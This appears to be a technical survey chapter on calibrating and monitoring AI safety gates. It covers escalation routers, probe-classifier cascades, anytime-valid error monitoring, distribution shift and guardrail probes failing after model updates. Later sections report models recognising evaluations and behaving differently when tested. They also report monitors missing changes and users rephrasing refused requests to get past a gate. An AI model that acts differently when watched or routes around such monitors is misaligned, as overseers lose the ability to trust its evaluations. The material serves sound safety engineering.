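When escalations differ in cost, the operator can limit the average cost instead. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CodeRescue*, do this for a system that writes programs. When a cheap model's program fails its tests, a router chooses among three actions: the cheap model repairs the program, the cheap model starts again with a new plan, or a stronger model takes over. The router gives each action $a$ a score $s(a)$ and picks the one with the highest value of $s(a)-\lambda c(a)$, where $c(a)$ is the action's cost. A larger penalty $\lambda$ can never lead the router to a more expensive action on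 the same problem. He and colleagues therefore choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n\,\hat C(\lambda)+c_{\max}}{n+1}\le B,$$

where $\hat C(\lambda)$ is the average cost over $n$ calibration failures, $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost and $B$ is the budget. The $c_{\max}$ plays the part of the extra 1 in an error budget.

The guarantee covers the average cost but not the share of problems solved, which can rise or fall as the penalty grows. On 360 test problems, He and colleagues measured that share with GPT-5.4-nano as the cheap model and GPT-5.4 as the stronger one.

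| Policy | Problems solved | Average cost (thousandths of a dollar) |
|---|---|---|
| Always start again with the cheap model | 45.3% | 1.59 |
| Router with a budget | 71.7% | 2.56 |
| Router without a budget | 81.7% | 5.51 |
| Always escalate | 68.6% | 7.22 |

The router with a budget cost 35% as much as constant escalation and solved slightly more problems. It could solve more because, for 28% of the problems, only the cheap model's second attempts succeeded.

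These results would look worse in real use, because the calibration and test sets included only problems that at least one of the three actions could solve. In the full collection, about half of the problems failed at first, and roughly three in five of those failures could not be solved by any of the three actions. If the router solved none of these, its 71.7% success rate on solvable failures would fall to about 29% across all failures. The cost guarantee does not cover unsolvable failures, since the calibration set contained none. To cover them, an operator would have to calibrate on every failed program, whether or not an action can solve it.

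### Cascades in production

A two-stage cascade uses $c_1+r\,c_2$ compute on average, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the compute used by the two checks and $r$ is the share of traffic that reaches the second. *Constitutional Classifiers++* shows how much compute a probe can save. In an earlier version of Anthropic's cascade, a small language model screened everything and escalated about 10% of traffic to a classifier that used three times as much compute. The small model accounted for 77% of the total. Replacing it with a probe, which uses almost no compute, and escalating 5.5% of traffic cut the total by a factor of about eight. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the new system uses about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on everything.

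The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the probe's score, weighted 55%, with the larger classifier's, weighted 45%. Anthropic ran the system in the background on live traffic for a month from December 2025, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. The larger classifier therefore cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated. The 0.05% includes any real attacks, so it is not a measured false alarm rate, but if nearly all traffic was harmless, the false alarm rate that month cannot have been much higher.

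The evidence on detection comes mainly from people Anthropic invited to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The previous generation of classifiers had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The improvement is plausible, but the count alone does not establish it.

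Google DeepMind's cascade for Gemini, described by Kramár and colleagues, uses two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe decides cases above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a prompted language model decides those in between. The cascade had a lower test loss than running Gemini 2.5 Flash on every case, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Anthropic's probe, in contrast, cannot trigger a refusal without the second stage.

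*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposes another way to choose doubtful cases, which is to send those closest to the median probe score to a classifier that uses more compute. This makes sense when good and bad cases are about equally common. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the requests near the median are almost all harmless, and few attacks would reach the second classifier.

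Anthropic set its thresholds from observed rates, such as a 0.1% flag rate on a public collection of chatbot conversations, rather than by a method with a finite-sample guarantee. Such a guarantee would be easy to add for false alarms. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 0.05% with 95% confidence requires at least 5,990 independent exchanges that people have labelled harmless, a tiny fraction of production traffic.

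## Checking the guarantee during deployment

The company certified its gate at a threshold of 0.40, but the certificate applies only while new requests resemble the 1,000 in the calibration set. The company therefore wants to keep testing whether the 5% limit holds as new labels arrive. We assume for now that staff mark every released answer right or wrong as soon as it goes out.

### Four promises about time

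Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, sort error guarantees into four kinds according to when they hold.

| Promise | What it means for a 5% limit | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Valid at a fixed sample size | One test, on a number of labels chosen in advance, supports the limit with 95% confidence | False certificates, if the company tests repeatedly and stops when it likes the result |
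| Valid at each single time | Each request has at most a 5% chance of an error, averaged over possible deployments | One deployment in twenty that gets everything wrong |
| Valid as a long-run average | The share of errors settles at or below 5% as the stream grows | A long run of errors at the start |
| Anytime-valid on the actual stream | With 95% probability, a stated bound holds at every moment of this deployment | A bound well above 5% early on |

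The company's certificate from learn then test is a fixed-sample guarantee, and conformal risk control gives a single-time guarantee. Khosravi and Huo argue that an organisation with a contractual error limit needs an anytime-valid guarantee. Their example is a hospital whose contract covers its own released answers at every moment, so neither other hospitals' good results nor a good average next year would make up for exceeding the limit now.

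### How a good average can hide a bad start

The best-known method with a long-run guarantee is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for prediction intervals. It adjusts the threshold after every result. For a gate, let $q_t$ be the threshold at request $t$, and let $e_t$ be 1 if that request ends in a wrong release and 0 otherwise. The update is

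$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. With a 5% target and a step of 0.005, a wrong release lowers the threshold by 0.00475, and any other outcome raises it by 0.00025. The two balance when one request in twenty ends in a wrong release.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0 or below, the gate releases nothing and makes no errors, so the threshold can never fall below $-\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ requests then gives

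$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t=\alpha T+\frac{q_1-q_{T+1}}{\gamma}\le\alpha T+\frac{q_1+\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

If the threshold starts at 0.5, the gate's error count can exceed 5% of requests by at most 101, whatever the data. Over a long stream, 101 extra errors hardly affect the average error rate.

An average error rate over many requests may not reveal a serious failure at launch. Suppose an outdated document makes every draft wrong at first, and the monitor gives each one a score of 0. The gate releases 106 wrong answers before it closes, then reopens for one request in every twenty and releases another wrong answer each time. After 1,000 requests, employees have received 150 answers, all of them wrong. If staff then fix the document and wrong answers go out on 5% of later requests, the average after 100,000 requests is 5.1%. The average would also be 5.1% if nobody ever fixed the document, because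 it counts wrong answers released as a share of all requests, and the gate would keep withholding nineteen wrong drafts for each one it released.

Adaptive conformal inference usually does much better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict stock-market volatility with intervals meant to be right 90% of the time, and measured accuracy over two-year windows. For all twelve stocks they examined, accuracy varied around 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce. When they used a fixed setting instead, accuracy strayed far from 90% for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

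A larger step limits early wrong releases but makes the threshold less stable. With a step of 0.05, at most 60 of the first 1,000 requests could end in a wrong release, but each error would move the threshold by almost 0.05. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that adapts to the size of the shift as requests arrive and gives bounds for shorter stretches of the stream.

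Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, studied how tightly an operator can control the average while keeping a gate accurate on stable data. With a constant step, the threshold keeps moving even when the data are stable, so the chance of an error on the next request fluctuates. They proved that a method can keep the average within a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the target and still match the accuracy of ordinary calibration on stable data, up to a constant factor. A tighter requirement necessarily reduces accuracy. Their method uses the ordinary calibrated threshold and overrides it only when the next result could break the limit on the average. For a gate, the override would be to abstain. With a constant of 1, at most 81 of the first 1,000 requests could end in a wrong release, compared with 150 in the earlier example.

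### Raising an alarm and certifying safety

The company can also leave the threshold alone and test whether the error rate has risen above 5%. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, do this with an e-process, the running measure of evidence used earlier to stop bad runs. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th labelled answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The evidence that the rate is above the limit $\alpha$ is

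$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\alpha)\bigr),$$

where the bet $\lambda_i$ depends only on earlier labels. If the company sets the bet to detect a rise to 10%, each wrong answer doubles the evidence and each correct one multiplies it by 0.947. The company raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20. If the chance of an error never exceeds 5%, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality.

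The absence of an alarm does not show that the error rate is below 5%. If the true rate is 6%, a test needs about 3,000 labels on average to raise an alarm, even with the best bet, so it could easily raise none in the first 1,000.

To certify that the rate is below the limit, the company has to reverse the test and collect evidence against the hypothesis that the rate is 5% or more. Suppose the true rate is 3% and the company bets accordingly. Each correct answer multiplies the evidence by 0.97/0.95, or 1.021, and each wrong one by 0.03/0.05, or 0.6. The average growth in the logarithm of the evidence is

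$$0.97\log\frac{0.97}{0.95}+0.03\log\frac{0.03}{0.05}\approx 0.00488$$

per label. The evidence has to reach 20, whose logarithm is 3.00, so the certificate needs about 3.00/0.00488, or 613 labelled releases. The same calculation gives the approximate averages below for other error rates. They assume that the company guesses the true rate correctly when it sets the bet. A worse guess takes longer.

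| True share of released answers that are wrong | Conclusion | Labels needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | below 5% | 59 |
| 2% | below 5% | 250 |
| 3% | below 5% | 613 |
| 4% | below 5% | 2,700 |
| 6% | above 5% | 3,000 |
| 7% | above 5% | 800 |
| 10% | above 5% | 150 |

The 59 in the first row is the same minimum as for a fixed sample.

Timans and colleagues point out that such a certificate remains valid only if the data never change. An assistant could be certified in March and exceed the limit in April, so the company should keep running the alarm test after certification.

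A long good period can also delay a later alarm. With the bet for 10%, a thousand labels at an error rate of 3% shrink the evidence so much that an alarm takes about 1,700 more labels if the rate then jumps to 10%. Timans and colleagues shorten the delay by using only recent labels, although this makes false alarms more likely when those labels are misleading. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) uses a test that resets the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Each reset gives the test another chance to raise a false alarm, so the alarm limit has to be higher. A limit of 200,000 keeps the probability of a false alarm within 10,000 requests to at most 5%. With that limit, an alarm takes about 590 labels at a true error rate of 10%.

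Timans and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier that had to flag unfamiliar images. They mixed growing numbers of these images into the stream. Raising an alarm whenever the observed average crossed the limit caused too many false alarms. The e-process kept false alarms within the target but took longer to detect real violations.

The guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it would not hold if a company monitored fifteen thresholds and always used the one that currently looked best.

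### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo's method, Conformal Selective Acting, tests many thresholds at once and accounts for choosing among them. They designed it for specialised models that an organisation keeps training during use. A program checks every draft immediately, for example by checking a drug dosage or searching for a cited court case. The method limits selective risk, counting an answer as wrong if it fails the check.

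For each candidate threshold $q$, let $A_t(q)$ be 1 if the gate would release draft $t$ at that threshold and 0 if it would not. Let $L_t$ be 1 if the draft fails the check. The method tracks the gated increment

$$X_t(q)=A_t(q)\,(L_t-\alpha).$$

With a 5% limit, this is 0.95 for a wrong draft that the gate would release, −0.05 for a correct one, and 0 for any draft it would withhold. Each threshold has its own e-process,

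$$E_t(q)=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\bigl(1-\lambda_s(q)\,X_s(q)\bigr),$$

which grows as evidence accumulates that the threshold is safe. This is the reversed test again, except that withheld drafts leave the evidence unchanged.

The factor $A_t(q)$ makes this a test of selective risk. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro had built a similar e-process without it in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024). When Khosravi and Huo applied that version to simulated data with a 10% target, the error rate across all requests was 4.2%, but 14.7% of released answers were wrong.

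The method uses a Bonferroni correction, which splits the total 5% evenly across fifteen thresholds, so each threshold needs evidence of 300 instead of 20. At a true error rate of 3%, reaching 300 takes about 1,170 labelled drafts instead of 613. The gate uses the loosest threshold certified so far and abstains on everything until it has one.

The guarantee does not require exchangeability, but it makes other assumptions:

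- Updates are predictable. The model, the score and the threshold for each request are fixed before the result of its check is known.
- Risk is monotone. A looser threshold never has a lower share of failures among the drafts it releases. Khosravi and Huo adjust the score on held-out data to achieve this, but later training could undo it.
- Drift is bounded. Once a threshold is safe, it stays nearly safe. Otherwise it could earn a certificate in a good period and keep it through a bad one.

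If drift is likely, the method can cancel all certificates at set times and start again. Khosravi and Huo suggest doing so every 1,000 to 2,000 requests, or every 200 to 500 if the model changes quickly. Recertifying takes about 100 to 400 requests each time. In their experiment on mathematics problems, the loosest safe threshold fell after three of the seven model updates, so permanent certificates would not have been safe.

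Even when the assumptions hold, the bound is not exactly $\alpha$. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, at every moment, the share of wrong answers among the $N$ released so far is at most

$$\alpha+\bar\nu+c_1\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)+\log\log(eN+e)}{N}}$$

plus a term that shrinks faster. Here $\bar\nu$ is an allowance for drift. Some slack is unavoidable, because if the first released answer is wrong, the error rate at that moment is 100%. Khosravi and Huo do not give a value for $c_1$. If it were 1, with $\delta$ at 5% and no drift, the square-root term would be about 7 percentage points after 1,000 releases and 2 points after 10,000. A hospital with a 5% contract would then have a proven limit of about 12% for its first thousand answers.

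Khosravi and Huo first tested the method on eight sets of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical questions. It never exceeded its limit in 480 simulated streams. But at a 5% limit, it found a usable threshold on only one of the eight sets, school mathematics. In the main comparison, which used limits between 5% and 25%, the method released 53% of answers on average. Each stream repeated the same questions thirty times in shuffled order, which gave the method far more labels than there were distinct questions.

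They then ran it at limits of 15% to 40% with five combinations of model and question set while training continued, and again recorded no violations. In all the tests, they counted violations only after the first 500 releases. In the mathematics experiment they also allowed for the slack, so a running error rate that peaked at 57.7% did not count as a violation of the 40% limit. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about early clusters of errors, which are the main reason to want an anytime-valid guarantee.

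The hardest tests used adversarial orderings, such as putting all the easy questions before the hard ones. They covered sixteen combinations of ordering, question set and limit, with ten streams each.

| Method | Combinations with a violation | Combinations with nothing released | Streams with a violation, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 9 | 36 |
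| Learn then test | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 | 0 | 135 |
| Release everything | 16 | 0 | 160 |

Conformal Selective Acting had no violations, but in nine of the sixteen combinations this was because it released nothing. Adaptive conformal inference did badly partly because it targets an average error rate close to the limit, so its running error rate easily exceeds the limit.

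The automatic check makes all of this much easier than it would be for the policy assistant. It labels every draft immediately and at almost no cost, including the drafts that the gate withholds. The company's staff would have to label more than a thousand drafts before the policy assistant could answer its first question, unless the company started from its existing calibration data. However, the guarantee covers only what the program checks.

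### When staff check only released answers

If the company's staff check only released answers, they learn nothing about drafts with scores above 0.40. They can find out that the threshold should be lower, but not that it could be higher. If a better model made 0.50 safe, the gate would still withhold the drafts between 0.40 and 0.50, and nobody would know that most of them were right. Khosravi and Huo note that their method remains valid in this situation but gets stuck at its current threshold. If it starts with no certified threshold, it never gets any labels.

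The company can fix this by having staff check a random sample of withheld drafts without sending them to employees. Staff can also sample released answers. If every draft has the same chance of being checked, the checked drafts represent the whole stream, and the company can run its tests on them directly.

The company may prefer to check risky answers more often. Of the 800 released answers in the calibration set, the 100 with the highest scores included 8 wrong ones, and the other 700 included 18. Suppose staff check all of the 100 and a random tenth of the 700. They label about 170 answers and find 9.8 errors on average, an error rate of 5.8%, while the true rate across all 800 is 3.25%. The company can correct the estimate by weighting each checked answer by one over its probability of being checked. The 1.8 errors from the lightly checked group then count as 18, and the total is 26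 out of 800.

Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro proved that an e-process with these weights remains anytime-valid when the system chooses the probability for each request from past data and the request itself, provided the probability never falls below a fixed minimum. Khosravi and Huo adapted this to their method. Because a single checked error can now count as ten, the bets must be smaller and evidence builds up more slowly. They tested it on mathematics problems with a 40% limit and 20 streams of 2,000 requests.

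| Share of drafts checked | Requests before the first certificate | Labels used by then | Drafts released | Streams with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 70 | 92.8% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 138 | 69 | 86.1% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 312 | 62 | 70.6% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 705 | 71 | 46.7% | 6 of 20 |

The first certificate took about 70 labels at every audit rate, so rarer audits delayed it without reducing the labeling needed. Violations also became more common as audits became rarer. With only 20 streams, this could partly be chance, but it is a reason not to rely on the theorem alone when audits are sparse.

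Sparse checks also delay alarms. If staff check 1% of answers at random, collecting 590 labels takes about 59,000 releases. Alarms come sooner if staff check few answers in normal times and every answer once recent results look bad. Cao proved that if the system decides when to check from past labels alone, and checks a share $b$ of requests in normal times, the worst-case delay is still at least about $1/b$ requests longer than the time needed to gather evidence with every label available. The extra delay arises because the change may come just after a check, and with 1% checks it is about 100 requests.

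Watching for changes in the requests can shorten this wait, since the system sees every request without running a check. Cao lets an unusual batch of requests trigger more checks but never an alarm, because a change in requests need not cause errors. A model that predicted income from Californian census data had an error rate of 17.1% in California. The people in Washington, D.C. and South Dakota differed from Californians by similar amounts, yet the error rate was 14.9% in Washington, D.C. and 27.8% in South Dakota. A harmless change may therefore lead the system to check nearly everything. The trigger also doesn't help when errors rise while the requests stay the same, as when someone edits a policy document and employees go on asking the same questions.

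### Late labels and substitutes for labels

Labels often arrive days after the answer. The tests remain valid if the company adds each result when it comes in, bases its bets and thresholds only on results it already has, and receives labels in an order that doesn't depend on whether the answers were right. If complaints reach the company within a day and confirmations take a month, the error rate will look much higher in the early labels than it really is. The company can avoid this by processing labels in the order of the original requests.

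Even a valid test can detect a problem late, because it has to wait for labels. If the assistant releases 400 answers a day and labels take five days, it releases another 2,000 answers before the first evidence of a problem arrives. At an error rate of 10%, about 200 of them are wrong.

Some methods try to do without labels. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) infer a minimum error rate from the share of cases in which a classifier is uncertain. The same idea can apply to the gate that withheld 116 of 1,000 drafts, 44 of them correct. If the gate later withholds 200 of every 1,000 drafts, and still only 44 of those are correct, at least 156 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong.

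This inference assumes something about unlabelled cases: the share of drafts that are correct but withheld has risen since calibration by no more than the current share that are wrong but released. A harmless new topic could violate this assumption. If all 84 additional withheld drafts per 1,000 were correct, the gate would withhold 128 correct drafts per 1,000. The assumption allows at most 92 (the original 44 plus the 48 wrong drafts that the gate releases), so the company could get a false alarm.

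The assumption protects only against false alarms. If an outdated document leads the model to give wrong answers that receive low risk scores, the gate withholds no more drafts than before and the method detects nothing. Schirmer and colleagues' method can therefore add an early warning but cannot certify that the error rate is low.

A few true labels make the check less dependent on such assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines predicted labels for many cases with true labels for a few. For example, another model might predict that 4% of all released answers are wrong. If staff check a random sample and find an error rate 2 percentage points higher than the model predicted for those same answers, the corrected estimate is 6%. Poor predictions make this estimate less precise but do not bias it.

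### Learning a threshold from user feedback

Users can also supply labels by marking answers with a thumbs up or down. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) introduces ExAUL, which uses this feedback to learn when to abstain. It treats each possible threshold as an arm in a bandit problem, in which a player chooses among slot machines and sees only the chosen machine's payout. For each request, ExAUL draws a threshold at random, favouring those that have done well so far.

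Feedback on one released answer applies to many thresholds. If a draft scores 0.31 and the user marks it wrong, it counts as an error for every threshold that would have released it. Lee and colleagues call this feedback unlocking. It lets ExAUL learn at about the same rate as a method that receives the correct answer every time, even if an adversary picks each question after seeing the system's earlier decisions.

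The guarantee takes many requests to become useful. The bound on how far selective risk can exceed the target shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of requests. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, Lee and colleagues' formula allows an excess of about 7.5 percentage points after 30,000 requests and one point after about 1.7 million, even if the system answers every request.

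Measured error rates were closer to the target. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to answer trivia questions and a harder set of real search queries, with another model supplying the feedback. With a 10% target and 60,000 questions, 7.0% of released answers were wrong when a fifth of the questions came from the harder set, and 13.8% when four-fifths did. In another test, a language model acted as the adversary. It began with hard questions, which led ExAUL to abstain more often, and then mixed in easy ones. Across 15,000 questions, ExAUL kept the error rate below its 20% target.

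ExAUL assumes that every released answer gets honest and accurate feedback, which the policy assistant's users usually cannot give. Even with perfect feedback, the system gets feedback on risky drafts only when it occasionally draws a loose threshold and releases them. If staff check withheld drafts instead, the company gets the same information without sending employees answers it has reason to doubt.

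## When deployment data differ from calibration data

The tests described so far can detect a rise in the company's error rate but not its cause, and the right fix depends on the cause. Changing the threshold is enough if the monitor has started scoring the same requests differently, but the company needs new labels if a policy document has gone out of date.

### What can change

The company calibrated its gate on 1,000 past requests. Later requests can differ from those in several ways, even if nobody is trying to defeat the gate.

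| What changes | Example | Can the company see it without labels? |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of requests | Questions about parental leave triple | Yes, in the requests |
| The share of drafts that are wrong | A confusing new policy doubles it, but right and wrong drafts score as before | Partly |
| The right answer to the same request | A policy changes and the model's documents do not | No |
| The score of the same request | The developer updates the model, or the company rewrites the instructions it puts before every question | Yes, by scoring old requests again |
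| What people do after a refusal | Employees rephrase until they get an answer | Yes, if it records whole conversations |

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested monitoring without labels by making controlled changes to about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection dataset. The monitoring detected every change that affected the transactions' features, but none that affected only the relation between those features and fraud.

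A gate can change its own deployment data, because users may rephrase a request when it withholds an answer. The company's certified gate releases 800 of 1,000 drafts, 26 of them wrong, and withholds 200, of which 94 are wrong. Suppose employees rephrase half of the withheld requests, the model gives the same answers again, and half of these now score below the threshold. The gate then releases 50 more answers, about 24 of them wrong, and selective risk rises from 3.25% to about 5.9%. The rephrasing is in effect a retry loop that the company's calibration did not include. The company can include it by counting each whole conversation as one case, but it has to record those conversations with the gate running, as with the logged agent episodes.

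### Models that recognise a test

To calibrate a gate against misuse or harmful agent behaviour, operators need examples of that behaviour. These are rare in real traffic, so operators often stage them. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, the staged examples don't represent deployment, and adding more of them doesn't fix this.

Calibration data can understate or overstate how often a model will misbehave in deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that a lack of failures in its alignment tests does not prove the model reliable in other settings, and that the results should be weighed alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition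 Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

It is less clear how much this awareness changes behaviour. The same paper cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. However, *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an experiment that suppressed the model's internal signals of being in a test. The model then cooperated more with misuse, though the effect on deception and power-seeking was limited.

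An operator can check whether a model recognises staged cases as tests by comparing how often it mentions being tested in those cases and in real traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports similar rates for the model Beam except on jailbreak tests, which an operator would most want to use to calibrate a misuse gate. According to the report, a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

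More realistic calibration cases reduce the mismatch with deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), simulating real use brought three measures of GPT-5.2's test awareness within a factor of 2.6 of their production values, while traditional evaluations were much further off. Reweighting staged cases would not have the same effect, because it cannot add behaviour that never occurs in a test.

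### How far the error rate can rise

For a change in the mix of requests, the company can work out a worst case. Let $P(x)$ be the share of calibration requests of kind $x$, $Q(x)$ the share in deployment, and $w(x)=Q(x)/P(x)$ the factor by which that kind has become more common. Let $L$ be 1 if a request ends in a wrong release and 0 otherwise. If scores and errors for a given request are unchanged, and no kind of request has become more than three times as common, then

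$$E_Q[L]=E_P[w(X)\,L]\le 3\,E_P[L].$$

A released-and-wrong rate of 5% can therefore reach at most 15%, and only if every wrong release comes from a kind of request whose share has tripled. Suppose requests about parental leave make up 5% of the total and 40% of them end in a wrong release, which accounts for 2 of the 5 percentage points. If the share of parental leave requests triples, the overall rate rises to 8.7%.

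Selective risk can more than triple, because the gate may also release fewer answers. The certified gate releases wrong answers to 2.6% of requests and withholds drafts for 20%, so 3.25% of the answers it releases are wrong. If both rates tripled, it would release wrong answers to 7.8% of requests and withhold drafts for 60%. It would then answer only 40% of requests, and 19.5% of those answers would be wrong, six times the original share.

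Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derived a bound that covers any kind of change. It uses total variation distance, the earlier measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. Let $Z$ be the sequence of $n$ calibration cases followed by the new case, and $Z^i$ the same sequence with the new case and case $i$ swapped. Write $R(Z)$ for the scores. A threshold calibrated for a false alarm rate of $\alpha$ then satisfies

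$$P(\text{false alarm})\le\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_{TV}\bigl(R(Z),R(Z^i)\bigr).$$

If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases doesn't change their joint distribution, so every distance is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds. If the cases are independent, each distance in the sum is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case. The factor of two is unnecessary when all the calibration cases come from one source and only the new case differs, because the threshold is already fixed when the new case arrives. If the two distributions are then 5 percentage points apart, the probability of any event can rise by at most 5 points.

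This bound is most useful for loose targets. A distance of 5 points can raise a 5% false alarm rate to 10%, and a 0.1% rate to 5.1%, which is 51 times the target. The bound has the advantage of depending on the scores, not on the text of the requests. If employees started writing in another language but acceptable answers still received the same distribution of scores, the false alarm rate would not change.

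### When the scores move

In a score shift, the requests and the right answers stay the same but the monitor scores them differently. Probes are especially prone to this because they read the model's activations, which change when the model is updated. A monitor that reads only text does not depend directly on the activations, although the updated model may write different answers for it to score.

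Let $S$ be an acceptable answer's score before the update, $S'$ its score afterwards and $t$ the threshold. The change in the false alarm rate is

$$P(S'>t)-P(S>t)=P(S\le t<S')-P(S'\le t<S).$$

The lost coverage equals the share of acceptable answers that cross the threshold upwards minus the share that cross downwards, because answers that stay on the same side don't affect it. Suppose the gate flagged 44 of the company's 880 correct answers, or 5%. After an update, 60 other correct answers cross upwards and 20 of the 44 cross downwards, so the gate now flags 84, or 9.5%. The net increase of 40 understates how much has changed, since 80 answers are treated differently. If 40 had crossed each way, 80 answers would still have been treated differently, but the rate would have stayed at 5%.

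The number of cases that cross the threshold depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose the scores of harmless requests are normally distributed and the threshold flags 1% of them, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Suppose the scores of harmful requests have the same spread, with a mean 2 standard deviations higher. The table shows the result when an update moves all scores by the same amount.

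| Shift in all scores, in standard deviations | False alarm rate | Harmful requests detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 20% | 0.92 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | 0.92 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 75% | 0.92 |

AUROC stays the same because it depends only on how cases rank. An operator who checks only AUROC after an update would not notice that the false alarm rate had risen to more than three times its target, or that the detection rate had fallen by nearly half. The same upward shift of half a standard deviation raises the false alarm rate proportionally more when the target is stricter, multiplying a 5% rate by 2.5 and a 0.1% rate by nearly 5.

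### Guardrail probes after a model update

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this on real models. They trained linear probes to tell harmful prompts from benign ones and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. Then they replaced the underlying model with its successor without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 public updates to models of up to 9 billion parameters, and tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, which gave 18 comparisons. They averaged each comparison over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, using one part of each split to set the threshold and the other to test it.

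They call it failing closed when the false alarm rate at least doubles, and failing open when it falls to half or less. The first nine comparisons mostly covered the step from a raw base model to its instruction-following version, and eight failed closed. In the other nine, which covered later releases and training steps, two failed closed and one failed open. Some examples:

| Update | False alarm rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
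|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

In the first row, the average false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The factor in the table is larger than the ratio of these two averages because it averages the ratio over the random splits. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 comparisons. Detection rose in all ten cases that failed closed, so the drawback there was extra false alarms. Only the second Mistral update failed open, and one case is too few to estimate how often updates do so.

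In the first group, Shire and Kim gave both models plain text, while in the second nearly all the models received prompts in their usual chat format. The gap could come from the prompt format or from the kind of update, so the results don't show that later updates are safer than the step from base to instruct.

Safety training moved the probe scores more than general training did. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for equal numbers of steps on general instructions and on a safety dataset. The error in the false alarm rate, measured on a logarithmic scale and averaged over layers, was more than five times as large after safety training as after general training. A safety update may therefore change an existing probe's false alarm rate more than a general update would.

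Shire and Kim also compared checks that an operator can run after an update without new labels. The simplest is to rescore stored benign prompts through the new model and count how many the old threshold flags. A smoother version, the estimated-rate check, uses the mean and standard deviation of those scores before the update ($\mu_0,\sigma_0$) and after it ($\mu_1,\sigma_1$). With $\bar\Phi$ for the upper tail of the normal distribution and $T$ for the threshold, the estimated change in the false alarm rate is

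$$G=\frac{\bar\Phi\bigl((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\bigr)}{\bar\Phi\bigl((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\bigr)},$$

and the check raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. The table covers 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group.

| Check | Failures caught | Unharmed cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false alarm rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count on stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
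| General test for any change in scores (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 96.6% | 54.3% |

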